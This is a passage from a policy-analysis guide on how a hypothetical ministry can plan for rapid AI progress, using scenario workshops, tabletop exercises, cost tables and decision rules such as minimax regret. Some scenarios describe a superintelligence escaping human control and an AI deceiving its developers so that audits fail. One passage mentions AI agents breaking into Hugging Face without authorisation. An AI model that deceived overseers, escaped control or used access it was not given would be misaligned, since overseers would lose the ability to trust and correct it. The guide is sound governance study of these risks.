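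The ministry can avoid most of this dispute by attaching probabilities to events rather than stories. Officials can define three outcomes for AI progress by 2030 that don't overlap (it slows, continues or takes off), and the expert panel can estimate the probability of each. Officials can then leave the probabilities out of their scenario workshops, so that nobody skips the unlikely futures, and use them when calculating which policy does best.

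### What other teams chose

The Centre for Future Generations listed 25 factors and kept nine, each framed as a yes-or-no question, such as whether AI could speed up AI research as a whole at least threefold. The team filtered the 512 possible combinations of answers and grouped them into about ten narratives. The published version, *The future of AI*, has five scenarios with two endings each.

The team explains why it excluded several scenarios, so readers can challenge its choices. It ruled out an AI arms race without automated AI research because it thought governments would not care enough. But governments might race because they expect automation soon. The team also left out futures in which very powerful open models circulate without large-scale misuse. It did not consider these futures unlikely, but it thought misuse mattered more to policymakers. A ministry that tested a ban on open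 models against the remaining scenarios would see the ban's benefits more clearly than its drawbacks.

The 25 factors included a jump from half-automated research to superintelligence in under a month. The team dropped this factor from its core list because it mainly raised the chance of misaligned AI. But speed also determines whether a government has time to act, so the ministry should restore it to the list.

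Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, took a different approach with the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank. In March 2025 they brought about 30 security officials, researchers and industry representatives together for a day. As Cass-Beggs and da Mota, in *AI National Security Scenarios*, explain, the organisers combined five rates of progress, two levels of human control and three patterns of competition to get 30 futures, and chose five:

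- AI progress stalls, but people use existing systems far more widely.
- AI falls just short of human level across the board and might leap ahead at any time.
- Two or more rivals each control a superintelligence.
- One company or country controls the only superintelligence.
- A superintelligence escapes human control.

The organisers deliberately favoured extreme scenarios because governments tend to neglect them. Unlike Take-Off, this set separates fast progress from loss of control. The organisers thought it highly unlikely that people could control a superintelligence, but included the possibility because some companies and policymakers are counting on it.

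The workshop also didn't rehearse futures in which AI reaches human level and stays there for some years, on the assumption that superintelligence would follow almost at once. Economists and forecasters dispute that assumption. If shortages of computing power hold back automated research, a government might have to live with human-level AI for a decade.

Cass-Beggs and da Mota sort the resulting policies into two groups. "No regrets" measures, such as protection for whistleblowers, help in most futures. "Necessary bets", such as an ability to stop anyone in the world from building superintelligence, prevent the worst outcome in one future. They recommend starting on both, because the costs are modest compared with the risks, and say that even a 5% chance of human-level AI or superintelligence within five years would make it irresponsible to have no plans. That is a good argument for having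 plans, but it does not show that any particular bet is worth making. The no-regrets label also needs checking, because their list includes encouraging the wide adoption of reliable AI, which might look like a mistake in the future where a system that seemed reliable turns against its operators.

The three teams reached similar conclusions, but not independently. Cass-Beggs and da Mota both advised the Centre for Future Generations, and so did two people who advised the UK office on its 2026 scenarios. If an intelligence explosion appears in all three teams' work, officials should not count that as three separate confirmations.

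### What a single detailed story adds

*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, follows one timeline in detail. A fictional American company automates its own research and reaches superintelligence within months. The story then splits into two endings, one in which the race continues and AI wipes out humanity, and another in which the developers slow down and keep control.

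Writing a scenario in this much detail means deciding who knows what, and when. "Automated research accelerates" doesn't specify whether the president hears of it before or after a foreign spy does, and a policy may depend on that order. Detail also gives critics specific claims to check and other researchers figures they can use. The Centre for Future Generations, for example, used the *AI 2027* team's estimates of available computing power as an upper limit for the training runs in its own scenarios.

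The same detail makes the story feel more likely than it is. As in the ministry's chain of claims, each added event can only lower the probability of the whole, but people often judge the more detailed story to be more likely. In an experiment published in 1983, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely a break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union was. They asked another group how likely a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by such a break was. The second group gave the higher probability, although its scenario could not happen without the break. The invasion supplied a reason for the break, which made the break easier to imagine.

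Readers can also make the opposite mistake of dismissing an intelligence explosion because one event in *AI 2027* is implausible. An explosion could happen in thousands of other ways. Officials can guard against both errors by deleting details one at a time and asking whether the policy still succeeds or fails for the same reason. Removing the leaked memo from Take-Off would change little, but the case for auditors who run their own tests would be much weaker without the hidden goals, so that is the detail to ask experts about.

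Scenarios that give dates for events also become outdated quickly. In the Centre for Future Generations' slowest scenario, finished in April 2025, AI progress has levelled off by late 2026. In reality, Anthropic reported a sharp rise in automated research that summer. Progress may still level off, but anyone using that scenario now would have to move its dates.

### Tabletop exercises

In a *tabletop exercise*, officials have to respond to a scenario with incomplete information and limited time, rather than just read it and imagine that they would respond sensibly. Each player receives a role, a short briefing and often some information that the others lack. The players decide what to do, a facilitator tells them what happened as a result, and new events arrive. Afterwards everyone discusses what went wrong.

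Suppose the ministry rehearses using its standby power (all details are illustrative). It is March 2029, and one company reports that AI did 60% of its research in the past six months, up from 30%. The company says that half the rise comes from a new way of counting. The player who runs the security service knows that a foreign state has tried to steal the model, but will mention it only if somebody asks. The minister has 15 minutes to decide whether to pause the training run, send in auditors or wait. If the minister orders a pause, the company appeals, and the players discover that the draft bill does not specify whether the run may continue in the meantime. In the last round, the company starts a similar run at its overseas data centre.

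An exercise like this can reveal a missing phone number, a power that nobody holds, or two officials who each think the other is in charge. One session is enough to find such a gap, and the ministry can then confirm it by reading the law. The exercise cannot show how likely an event is. If four out of five groups order the pause, that does not mean a real minister would do so 80% of the time, because the participants do not risk losing an election or a company.

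RAND, an American research institute, uses this format in its Infinite Potential series, in which players act as senior US officials during an AI crisis. In Intelligence Rising, a longer-running game, players lead governments and AI companies as the technology advances. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 of these games, played over four years. Races between the players were often destabilising, and players usually had to cooperate to avoid disaster. They reached international agreements but had trouble making them last. Cyber security mattered a great deal, because a player could lose its lead if a rival stole its technology.

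These findings rest on the experience of the people who ran the games, who may remember dramatic sessions best. A game's rules also shape what its players do. If the rules heavily reward whoever builds the strongest AI first, players will race. Organisers could test how much the result depends on the rules by changing the reward in half the games, and they could have outsiders record what happens.

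The Canadian workshop shows how participants' conclusions can repeat the organisers' assumptions. The group that discussed stalled progress concluded that the spread of existing AI would transform national security even without better models. That may well be right, but the scenario already described a world transforming itself by adopting AI that had barely improved. The group's more specific worries, such as security services missing a shift in the threat because they are slow to adopt new tools, are more useful because officials can check them.

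### Testing one existing policy

The UK office calls this *stress testing*. Suppose the ministry already asks its two frontier companies to report voluntarily, once a year, how much of their research is done by AI (again illustrative). Officials could test the arrangement in a day.

1. Write down what the policy is for, in terms that allow it to fail. Here, the ministry must learn of a sharp acceleration within three months.
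2. List what has to be true for it to work. The companies must answer honestly, the measure must keep its meaning, and the acceleration must happen at one of these two companies.
3. Adapt the scenarios to the country. The UK set puts the leading companies in the United States, which would mislead a ministry that has two of its own.
4. Agree what counts as working, needing repair and failing before anyone discusses a scenario, so that nobody can move the standard to save a favourite.
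5. Take the scenarios one at a time and find the first condition from step 2 that breaks. Ask one official to defend the policy and another to attack it.
6. Add a shock. The UK office suggests asking what happens if a trusted policy fails, if a trend stops, or if something happens that nobody expects.
7. Look for repairs that help in several scenarios, and give each one an owner and a date.

| Scenario | Does the annual return work? | Repair |
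|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Yes: AI speeds up research but does not take it over | None |
| Open Frontier | No: too many developers are at the frontier for two returns to cover | Extend reporting to other developers |
| Augmented Growth | Partly: standards exist, but compliance is hard to confirm | Add outside auditors |
| Transformation Economy | Partly: AI does much of the research, and a year between returns is too long | Report every quarter |
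| Take-Off | No: the system deceives its own developers, so honest companies file false returns | Auditors run their own tests, with monthly reports |

More frequent reports and outside auditors each help in more than one scenario, so the ministry would look at those first, though they would add very little in Slow Burn. The table does not show whether they are worth their cost.

### Signs of a poor set

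A well-written set of scenarios can still mislead the minister, because one future is often plainly the favourite. If a set has a dull future, a frightening one and a pleasant one in the middle, most readers will plan for the pleasant one. Augmented Growth carries some of this risk, because it combines a boom, new jobs and mostly secure AI. The UK office also encourages departments to pick a future they want and work backwards from it, which is useful as long as they do not mistake it for the future they should expect.

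Other sets leave out the extremes. The UK's Department of Health and Social Care adapted the office's scenarios by assuming advanced AI, and kept only the three with the most capable systems. This was reasonable because it wanted to study how the health service would use AI, but these three scenarios can't show which investments would be wasted if progress slowed. The office's full set has no scenario in which an intelligence explosion happens before 2029. If the ministry needs three years to pass a law and train auditors, it could be ready just in time. But Cass-Beggs and da Mota warn that human-level AI might be only one or two years away, in which case the bill would come too late and emergency plans would matter most. The ministry should add a scenario with an explosion in 2027, even if most of its panel thinks it unlikely.

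The worst fault in a set of scenarios is that none of them would change a decision. To check for this, officials can ask each participant which of the four policies they prefer before the workshop and again after each scenario. If nobody switches, either the preferred policy is robust or the scenarios don't test it hard enough. To find out which, the policy's strongest opponent can write one more scenario, as plausible as the others, in which the policy fails badly. An opponent of the standby power could base one on the favouritism that Chan and colleagues warn of.

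## Comparing policies when the probabilities are disputed

Officials can still compare the four policies when the ministry's hypothetical panel is split between 1% and 40% on the probability of take-off. They estimate what each policy would cost in each possible future, then calculate how likely take-off would have to be for a different policy to have the lowest expected cost. After that, they need to judge only whether the probability is above or below a threshold, which is easier than estimating the probability itself.

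### The cost table

The ministry considers three futures: AI progress slows down, continues steadily or takes off. It measures financial costs, lost research and harm to people on a single scale of loss, where 100 is the loss if AI progress takes off and the government has done nothing. All the figures are illustrative.

| Policy | Slowdown | Steady progress | Take-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 10 | 100 |
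| Reporting and audits | 1 | 11 | 80 |
| Standby power | 4 | 14 | 50 |
| Cap now | 20 | 30 | 40 |

Under steady progress, every row includes 10 for harms such as fraud and job losses that none of the four policies would prevent. The cap causes large losses in the two slower futures because it holds back useful research for no benefit, but it limits the damage in take-off more than the other policies do.

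Let p be the probability of take-off, and suppose the other two futures are equally likely, so that each has a probability of (1 − p)/2. The expected cost of waiting is

0 × (1 − p)/2 + 10 × (1 − p)/2 + 100p = 5 + 95p

The same steps give 6 + 74p for reporting, 9 + 41p for the standby power and 25 + 15p for the cap. A *break-even probability* is the value of p at which two policies have the same expected cost:

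- Waiting and reporting: 5 + 95p = 6 + 74p, so 21p = 1 and p = 4.8%.
- Reporting and the standby power: 6 + 74p = 9 + 41p, so 33p = 3 and p = 9.1%.
- The standby power and the cap: 9 + 41p = 25 + 15p, so 26p = 16 and p = 61.5%.

Waiting is therefore cheapest below 4.8%, reporting from there to 9.1%, the standby power up to 61.5%, and the cap above that.

A simple formula gives these figures more quickly. If a stricter policy costs e more when there is no take-off and saves s when there is, it is worth adopting once p exceeds e/(e + s). Moving from reporting to the standby power costs 3 more in the slower futures and saves 30 in take-off, so the threshold is 3/33, or 9.1%. The equal split between slowdown and steady progress makes no difference here, because the difference in cost between any two policies is the same in both futures.

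The two camps on the panel disagree about what to do as well as about the odds. At 1% the minister should wait, and at 40% the minister should take the standby power. Averaging the two estimates does not settle the choice, because one method gives 7.6%, which favours reporting, and another gives 20.5%, which favours the standby power. If the true probability is 1%, the standby power is worse than waiting by 3.5. If it is 40%, waiting is worse than the standby power by 17.6. A minister who cannot tell which camp is right therefore has some reason to prefer the standby power to waiting, because wrongly choosing it is the smaller mistake.

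The review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends using forecasts to structure scenarios. It warns against optimising policy around a single estimate or planning only for futures that seem comfortable and probable.

### Two rules that need no probabilities

*Regret* is how much worse a policy is than the best available policy for the future that occurs. The lowest costs in the three futures are 0, 10 and 40, so subtracting each from its column of the cost table gives the regrets.

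| Policy | Slowdown | Steady progress | Take-off | Largest regret | Largest cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 60 | 60 | 100 |
| Reporting and audits | 1 | 1 | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| Standby power | 4 | 4 | 10 | 10 | 50 |
| Cap now | 20 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 40 |

Under *minimax regret*, the ministry chooses the standby power, the policy whose largest regret is smallest. Under the worst-case rule, which decision theorists call *maximin*, it compares only each policy's largest cost and chooses the cap.

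The worst-case rule uses very little of the table. It would still select the cap if the cap led to a loss of 39 in a slowdown and waiting led to no loss. Minimax regret also counts the losses from unnecessary caution, which makes it easier to defend to an industry minister. But each rule gives the same result whether take-off has a probability of 40% or one in a billion. In practice, whoever chooses which futures to list is also deciding which ones are likely enough to matter.

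### How far the costs decide the answer

An official could accept every step so far and still object that the costs are made up, so the next table changes one assumption at a time. Its first three columns of figures show the probability of take-off at which each policy stops being the cheapest.

| Change | Wait up to | Reporting up to | Standby power up to | Minimax regret | Worst-case rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
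| None | 4.8% | 9.1% | 61.5% | Standby power | Cap |
| The standby power fails half the time (65 in take-off) | 4.8% | 16.7% | 39.0% | Cap | Cap |
| Officials misuse the standby power (10 and 20 in the slower futures) | 4.8% | 23.1% | 50.0% | Standby power | Cap |
| Nobody acts on the reports (95 in take-off) | 7.4% | Never cheapest | 61.5% | Standby power | Cap |
| Companies respond to the cap by moving abroad (60 in take-off) | 4.8% | 9.1% | 100% | Standby power | Standby power |
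| Take-off is ten times as costly under every policy | 0.5% | 1.0% | 13.8% | Cap | Cap |

The case for the standby power depends heavily on whether the power would work. Under the first change, a failed pause leaves the country no better off than reporting alone, at a cost of 80, so a power that fails half the time has an average cost of 65. Under minimax regret, the ministry would switch to the cap if the power failed more than a third of the time. Misuse matters more to people who think take-off is fairly unlikely. If favouritism and needless pauses raised the power's cost by 6 in the slower futures, the ministry would choose reporting at the pooled estimate of 20.5%.

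The cap's figures are also uncertain. If its take-off cost were 50 or more, the cap would be no better than the standby power in any future, and nobody would have a reason to choose it. Companies moving abroad or lost growth could raise the cost that far. Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, compared a simulated economy that kept AI as a set of tools with one that let autonomous AI agents work and replicate themselves. Between 2025 and 2045, the economy with agents grew faster by a mean of 3.8 percentage points a year and a median of 2.6. A tools-only policy would need other benefits worth 1.2 to 2.8 times annual GDP to justify forgoing that growth, which is far more than most people would guess a cap could cost. But the model assumes that developers have solved the safety problem and that the transition is cheap, and a tools-only policy restricts AI much more severely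 than a limit on the size of training runs would.

The cap might also cost very little in a slowdown, since few companies would want to exceed it. Suppose it cost 5 in a slowdown and 45 under steady progress. The break-even point would still be 61.5% if the two were equally likely, but it would fall to 46% if slowdown were three times as likely as steady progress. Analysts would then need to estimate the split between the slower futures, which made no difference in the original table.

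A minister should see both the original table and the table of changes. Waiting and reporting look reasonable only if take-off is unlikely and its cost is close to the ministry's figure. The standby power does well over a wide range of probabilities and costs, but only if the authority can use it in time, so that is the assumption to check first. The calculation also leaves out the value of a warning. Including it would make reporting look better.

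### Robust Decision Making

Officials can do all this by hand with four policies, three futures and six sets of costs. Real decisions involve far more uncertain quantities, and these quantities interact. *Robust Decision Making* (RDM), which Robert Lempert and others at RAND developed around 2000, uses computers to do a similar analysis on a much larger scale. Analysts look for a *robust policy*, one that does acceptably well across many futures, even if it is not the best in any of them.

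In *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013) describe this as running the analysis backwards. Instead of predicting the future and then choosing a policy, analysts begin with a proposed policy and ask what would have to be true for it to fail. The process has four steps:

1. The people involved in the decision agree on their goals, the options and the uncertain quantities.
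2. Analysts run a computer model hundreds or thousands of times, each time with a different set of assumptions, and record how the policy performs.
3. They search the results statistically for the few conditions that separate failures from successes.
4. Decision-makers weigh the policy against alternatives, or revise it to deal with its weaknesses and go back to the beginning.

In 2007 RAND used the method with a water agency in Southern California whose long-range plan ignored climate change. The agency counted the plan as a failure if its total cost, including shortages, was at least 20% above the original estimate. The plan failed in 120 of 200 simulated futures. Three of the six uncertain quantities explained the failures, but only in combination: at least 10% less rain, at least 3% less of that rain reaching the aquifers, and an unexpectedly large effect of climate change on imported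 water.

The agency then tried an adaptive version of the plan. It would start with the same actions, compare supply with demand every five years and respond if the gap passed a set limit. This change alone cut the failures to about 30. The version the agency adopted, with more water recycling and more storage for dry years, failed in 25. Even customers who doubted climate change could support it, because they did not have to agree on a forecast.

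In another case, one hidden assumption determined the result. In 2007 the US Congress had to decide whether to renew a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury estimated that renewal would cost taxpayers money. RAND varied 17 quantities and found that two mattered most: the likelihood of an attack causing more than $40 billion in losses, and the share of uninsured losses that a future Congress would pay for. The two agencies had assumed that Congress would pay nothing towards those losses, but the guarantee saved taxpayers money at almost any other level of compensation.

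The ministry could apply the same steps to its standby power with a very small model (again illustrative). It varies three quantities:

- The country gets 3, 9 or 18 months' warning.
- The authority needs 2, 6 or 12 months to enforce a pause, including any appeal.
- A company can move none, half or all of its training abroad.

The policy works if the pause takes effect within the warning time and at least half of the training remains in the country. It works in 12 of the 27 combinations. In nine of the 15 failures the company can move everything abroad, and in the other six the authority is too slow. If officials redraft the bill so that a pause starts before the appeal and always within two months, the policy works in 18 cases. The nine remaining failures come from relocation, which better drafting cannot fix, so the ministry would need an agreement with the countries where companies might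 go.

Very little work of this kind exists for AI policy. The closest example, *Managing AI's Economic Future* (Sytsma, 2025), tested 81 packages of incentives for automation across thousands of simulated futures. Every one of the best-performing packages included strong incentives for automation that improves processes machines already carry out, as opposed to automation that replaces human workers. The study applies RDM to growth and inequality. It does not test whether a government should audit AI companies or pause their training runs, so it cannot settle the ministry's choice.

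Others have only proposed such work. *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI*, a proposal on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls for shared software that think tanks could use to test their AI policies against tens of thousands of futures. Its author knew of nobody doing this for AI governance, and worried that think tanks would lack the staff to adopt it. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) recommends RDM for deciding which emergency capabilities a government should build.

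The lack of examples may be partly because the modelling is hard. RAND's water model drew on established knowledge of rainfall and aquifers. A model of an intelligence explosion would need equations for research bottlenecks and the behaviour of rival governments, and experts dispute both. If the model is bad, thousands of runs can all be wrong in the same way. Lempert has since stressed using several competing models, which would guard against this. The ministry would want at least one model in which shortages of computing power stop an acceleration and one in which they do not.

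### Whether "good enough" is a sound rule

*Robust satisficing* means choosing a policy that does well enough across many futures, instead of the one that is best on average. It sounds sensible, but philosophers had hardly examined it until Mogensen and Thorstad (2020) asked in *Tough enough?* whether it can be justified. Thorstad also wrote the critique of the singularity hypothesis discussed earlier.

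Supporters of robust decision making (RDM) often say that older methods fail under deep uncertainty. Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) point out that even if this is true, it does not show that RDM does better than other alternatives, and nobody has yet seen how decisions made with it turn out over many decades. In the published version of their paper, they add that existing studies look at how decision-makers use and perceive the tools today. The case for RDM's decision rule therefore has to rest mostly on whether its reasoning is sound.

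The main argument for it is that a policy that looks best on one estimate could be disastrous on others that the evidence does not rule out. The ministry would take this risk if it settled on 1% and waited. The argument is an objection to relying on a best guess, as the philosopher John Broome recommends when he advises governments to do their best with probabilities and then choose the policy with the highest expected value.

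Some rules use the whole range of probabilities, from 1% to 40%, but Mogensen and Thorstad think several of them give extreme estimates too much weight. One rule permits any policy that is best at some probability in the range, so the ministry could choose anything except the cap. Another compares policies by their expected cost at the least favourable probability. That is 40% for all four policies, and the standby power has the lowest expected cost, at 25.4. If a single expert raised the top of the range to 65%, the cap would beat the standby power, 34.8 to 35.7, whatever the other 19 experts thought.

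Robust satisficing takes more of the range into account. Suppose the minister will accept an expected cost of up to 30. Waiting meets this limit up to a 26% chance of take-off, reporting up to 32%, and the cap up to 33%. The standby power meets it across the whole range, so the ministry would choose it under this rule. But the choice depends heavily on the minister's limit. With a limit of 45, all four policies would pass across the whole range. With a limit of 10, reporting would pass over slightly more of the range than waiting, and the standby power would pass over less of it than either.

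A deeper problem is that the rule may depend on the probabilities it is supposed to avoid. Analysts have to count futures to say that a policy does well in "most" of them, and counting them equally is much like treating them as equally likely. In the small model of the standby power, adding a fourth warning time of 24 months would raise the original policy's success rate from 44% to 50% without any new evidence. Similarly, an official who gives equal weight to every probability estimate between 1% and 40% is in effect using the average, 20.5%, to calculate expected cost.

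Mogensen and Thorstad offer a partial answer, which is that the evidence may be so poor that no single probability is correct. Weighting the estimates would then not mean guessing which one is true. They are unsure how many people this will persuade. The argument also does not extend to counting futures, because exactly one future will happen. Officials can at least avoid presenting a share of model runs as a probability. The conditions under which a policy fails are more useful, and they do not depend on how many runs the analysts did.

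It is also unclear why analysts should prefer robust satisficing, which looks for policies that are good enough in many cases, to looking for policies that are best in many cases. Mogensen and Thorstad compare the choice to an election in which each plausible probability estimate counts as one voter. Suppose 60% of voters prefer a climate policy that combines a tax with a subsidy, and 40% prefer a tax alone. If someone splits the combined policy into two nearly identical versions, each may get 30%, and the tax wins with 40%. Approval voting avoids this problem because people vote for every option they find acceptable, so they can support both versions. Robust satisficing avoids it too, which matters in policy work because officials can divide any proposal into as many versions as they like.

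That advantage disappears if "good enough" means low regret, as RDM analysts usually define it. Suppose someone adds a total ban on frontier AI to the ministry's list, costing 45 in a slowdown, 55 under steady progress and 5 in take-off. The lowest cost in take-off falls from 40 to 5, so the standby power's largest regret rises from 10 to 45 and the cap's from 20 to 35. The ban's largest regret is 45. Under minimax regret, adding the ban would therefore make the ministry switch from the standby power to the cap, even though it would not choose the ban.

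Mogensen and Thorstad therefore prefer a fixed limit, especially where catastrophe is possible. A disaster that makes the planet uninhabitable is just as bad if nothing could have prevented it. Analysts who use a fixed limit also need to remove any policy that does worse than another in every future, since both might otherwise count as good enough. Mogensen and Thorstad still reach no firm verdict, because other voting methods might suit the problem better than approval voting.

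### Small chances of enormous loss

Making take-off ten times as costly, the last change in the table, affects the answer most. A take-off cost of 100 might be reasonable for mass unemployment and a few serious accidents, but not for human extinction. If extinction is possible, the ministry has to decide how much weight to give it.

Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2023) that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending much more on preventing catastrophes than governments do. Transport departments put a monetary value on preventing a death, and fund road improvements that are expected to cost less than that per death prevented. Shulman and Thornley apply the same reasoning to nuclear war, pandemics and AI.

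Suppose a country has 50 million people and its government values preventing a death at £2 million. A policy that cut by 0.01 percentage points, or one in 10,000, the chance of an AI disaster that killed everyone would prevent 5,000 deaths there on average. It would be worth spending up to £10 billion on the policy, without counting any benefit to foreigners or future generations.

Leaving out future generations is deliberate. Some philosophers argue that preventing extinction matters mainly because of the vast number of people who might live later. Shulman and Thornley object that this argument could require extreme sacrifices from people alive today, which democratic governments cannot impose. They think cost-benefit analysis would achieve nearly as much and that voters could accept it.

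The weak point is the estimate of how much a policy reduces the risk. Road engineers can count accidents before and after they build a barrier, but nobody can measure a one in 10,000 change in the chance of extinction. If the true figure were one in a million, the same policy would be worth £100 million. Shulman and Thornley also rely on estimates of the overall risk, such as Toby Ord's 2020 estimate of a one in ten chance of an existential catastrophe from AI within a century. An official who rejects that estimate would value the policy at much less.

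#### When the average has no limit

The economist Martin Weitzman found that extreme enough losses can make this kind of calculation fail. His *dismal theorem*, from a 2009 paper on climate change, concerns what people should give up now to be slightly better off in a future that might be terrible. Extra income is worth more to the poor than to the rich, and in a standard economic model its value grows without limit as consumption falls towards zero. Analysts who must estimate the spread of possible outcomes from limited data also get *fat tails*, meaning that the probability of extreme outcomes falls slowly as they get worse. Under these two conditions, the value of the extra income rises faster than the probability falls, so its average is infinite. Society should then be willing to give up almost everything for a little more security.

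A simpler example shows how an expected loss can be infinite. Suppose a loss of 100 has some probability, a loss of 200 has half that probability, a loss of 400 has a quarter, and so on. Each adds the same amount to the expected loss, so the total grows without limit. If the probability instead fell to a quarter each time the loss doubled, each contribution would be half the one before, and the total would be only twice the first. Nobody has data good enough to tell these two patterns apart for an event that has never happened.

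William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that the theorem holds only if the tail is fat enough and the harm to people grows without limit as their consumption approaches zero. Neither condition is obviously true, and people accept small risks of death every day in exchange for modest benefits. Weitzman recognised that limiting the size of the loss makes the expected loss finite, but the result then depends on the limit, for which there is little evidence. A ministry also cannot use an infinite expected loss to choose between policies, because any policy that slightly reduced the risk of any catastrophe would have infinite value.

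#### Precaution

Many governments have endorsed a form of the *precautionary principle*, a guide to acting before the science is certain. Under the version in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full certainty does not justify postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Applied to AI, the principle is a reason not to wait for proof before passing a law, but it does not determine which law to pass, because reporting and the standby power could both count as cost-effective.

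Stronger versions of the precautionary principle put the burden of proof on whoever wants to proceed. An AI company would have to show that a training run was safe before starting it, which supports a cap on training. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a principle this strong forbids every option, because precautions carry risks too. A cap might let a less careful country take the lead or delay a cure for cancer, and nobody can prove that it would not.

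The philosopher Stephen Gardiner (2006) argues in *A Core Precautionary Principle* that governments should follow the worst-case rule only if they have no reliable probabilities, care little about gains beyond what the safest option guarantees, and face unacceptable outcomes under the other options. They should also consider only realistic threats. The ministry could claim that it has no reliable probabilities. But it does care about the medical and economic gains that a cap might delay, and in its table even the cap leaves a cost of 40 in take-off. With those figures, Gardiner's principle does not support the cap. It might if take-off threatened extinction and the cap could reliably prevent it, though one country's cap probably could not.

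#### The objection that tiny probabilities would rule

If a large enough loss justifies action however improbable it is, people can control policy by inventing disasters. In Nick Bostrom's *Pascal's Mugging* (2009), a mugger with no weapon persuades Blaise Pascal to hand over his wallet by promising an astronomically large reward. Pascal thinks the promise is almost certainly false, but the reward is so large that the expected value still favours handing over the wallet. A ministry that reasoned this way might spend its whole budget on whichever threat had the largest claimed losses, even if the threat was almost certainly not real.

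One reply is that an intelligence explosion is more probable than that kind of threat. Even the sceptics on the invented panel put the probability at 1%, and governments regulate aircraft and nuclear plants to reduce much smaller risks. This is a good argument for taking the risk seriously, but a weaker one for any particular policy, because a single country's audit law might reduce the chance of catastrophe by a tiny amount that nobody can estimate.

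Another reply is to ignore probabilities below some limit, such as one in a million. People do this in daily life, but the result depends on how they divide up the risk. A danger of one in a million a day adds up to about one in 2,700 a year, so an official could decide whether the danger counts by choosing the period. Officials who use a limit should apply it to the total probability of a disaster, by all routes and over the whole period the decision covers.

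The standby power might slightly lower the chance that AI escapes control, but it might also slightly raise the chance that a future government uses that authority to seize power. If nobody can say which effect is larger, these extreme outcomes give no reason to prefer either policy, and the decision should rest on effects that people can estimate.

The ministry can limit the problem by calculating how large the loss from take-off would have to be to change the choice. At a 1% chance of take-off, reporting becomes cheaper than waiting once take-off costs about five times the figures in the original table. The standby power becomes the cheapest option at about ten times those figures, and the cap only at about 158 times. A sceptic might well accept that take-off could be ten times worse than the ministry assumed, and so accept the standby power without changing their mind about the odds. Anyone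 who wants the cap at those odds has to publicly defend a far larger estimate of the loss.

### Resilience instead of restriction

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject much of this approach. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new technology slowly even when it improves quickly. They also argue that an extremely intelligent system can have little power, as long as people decide what it controls.

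Some analysts call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk because researchers do not know whether the true risk is zero, and further observation might settle the question. It differs from a coin toss, where the chance of heads is known to be one half. These analysts therefore doubt that officials should assign the risk a probability and multiply it by the harm, and would rather spend money on finding out whether the risk exists.

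"AI as Normal Technology" mainly recommends resilience, which means improving society's ability to withstand and recover from harm from any source. This includes better cyber defences, incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. The paper opposes what it calls nonproliferation, which tries to keep powerful AI in a few hands, because such rules are hard to enforce, concentrate power and leave defenders with fewer tools. If the few permitted companies fail, there may be no backup. If AI is a normal technology, restrictions designed for superintelligence would do real damage for no benefit.

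The cost table can show when this argument works. If resilience halved the cost of take-off under every policy, the three break-even probabilities would rise from 4.8% to 9.1%, from 9.1% to 16.7%, and from 61.5% to 76.2%. At the pooled estimate of 7.6%, the ministry would then wait instead of requiring reports. Good defences therefore make restrictions less attractive, but at 20.5% the ministry would still choose the standby power.

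Some resilience measures are worth having however unlikely take-off is. Suppose emergency plans cost 0.5 in every future, save 2 under steady progress by helping with ordinary AI accidents, and save 10 in take-off. If steady progress has at least a 25% chance, the plans' expected savings cover their cost even if take-off is impossible. The plans also meet both criteria that *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* gives for setting priorities under deep uncertainty, because they are useful across many futures and offer low-cost protection against the worst ones. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) similarly argues that the United States should aim to avoid strategic disaster and keep its long-term options open whatever course AI takes, without trying to slow AI down.

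Speed is the main difficulty with relying on resilience alone. Societies become resilient partly by learning from failures, and an intelligence explosion would leave them little time to learn from one failure before the next. Recovery is also impossible after extinction, and it may be impossible after a permanent seizure of power.

AI companies can automate their own research without waiting for hospitals or banks to change, so slow adoption is less reassuring than it looks. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that a system inside a company still has little power over the outside world. The break-in at Hugging Face weakens that answer, since nobody had decided to give OpenAI's agents access. But Hugging Face survived and OpenAI contained the agents, as should happen in a resilient system. One incident of that size is weak evidence of whether the same defences would hold against a much more capable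 system.

The disagreement is narrower for the ministry's reporting option than for its cap. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan, Kapoor and members of the *AI 2027* team agreed that a secret intelligence explosion would be bad and that governments should be on the lookout for one. The ministry cannot do that without the power to compel companies to answer its questions.

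## Choosing warning signs and deciding in advance when to act

A government watching for an intelligence explosion has to decide what to measure and how to respond when the measurements change. A *warning sign* is a measurable quantity whose change shows which future is coming about. A *trigger* is a level of that quantity at which the government has agreed in advance to take a particular action. Without triggers, officials would have to argue about what each new reading meant while AI progress kept accelerating.

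### What makes a sign useful

A good warning sign changes early in a take-off. Job losses across the economy would be a poor one, because AI companies could automate their own research long before they affected anyone else's work. The sign also has to differ between steady progress and take-off. AI companies' revenue would probably rise in both, so the ministry could not use a rise to tell which was happening. The sign should also be hard to manipulate, and someone outside the company should be able to check it.

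These requirements conflict. Outsiders can check test scores, which rise before companies change how they work, but they do not show how much research AI actually does. Company records can show that, but outsiders rarely see them.

### The candidates

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures and describes the weaknesses of each. The table covers the measures that matter most to the ministry.

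| Sign | What a rise would suggest | What else could explain it | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|---|
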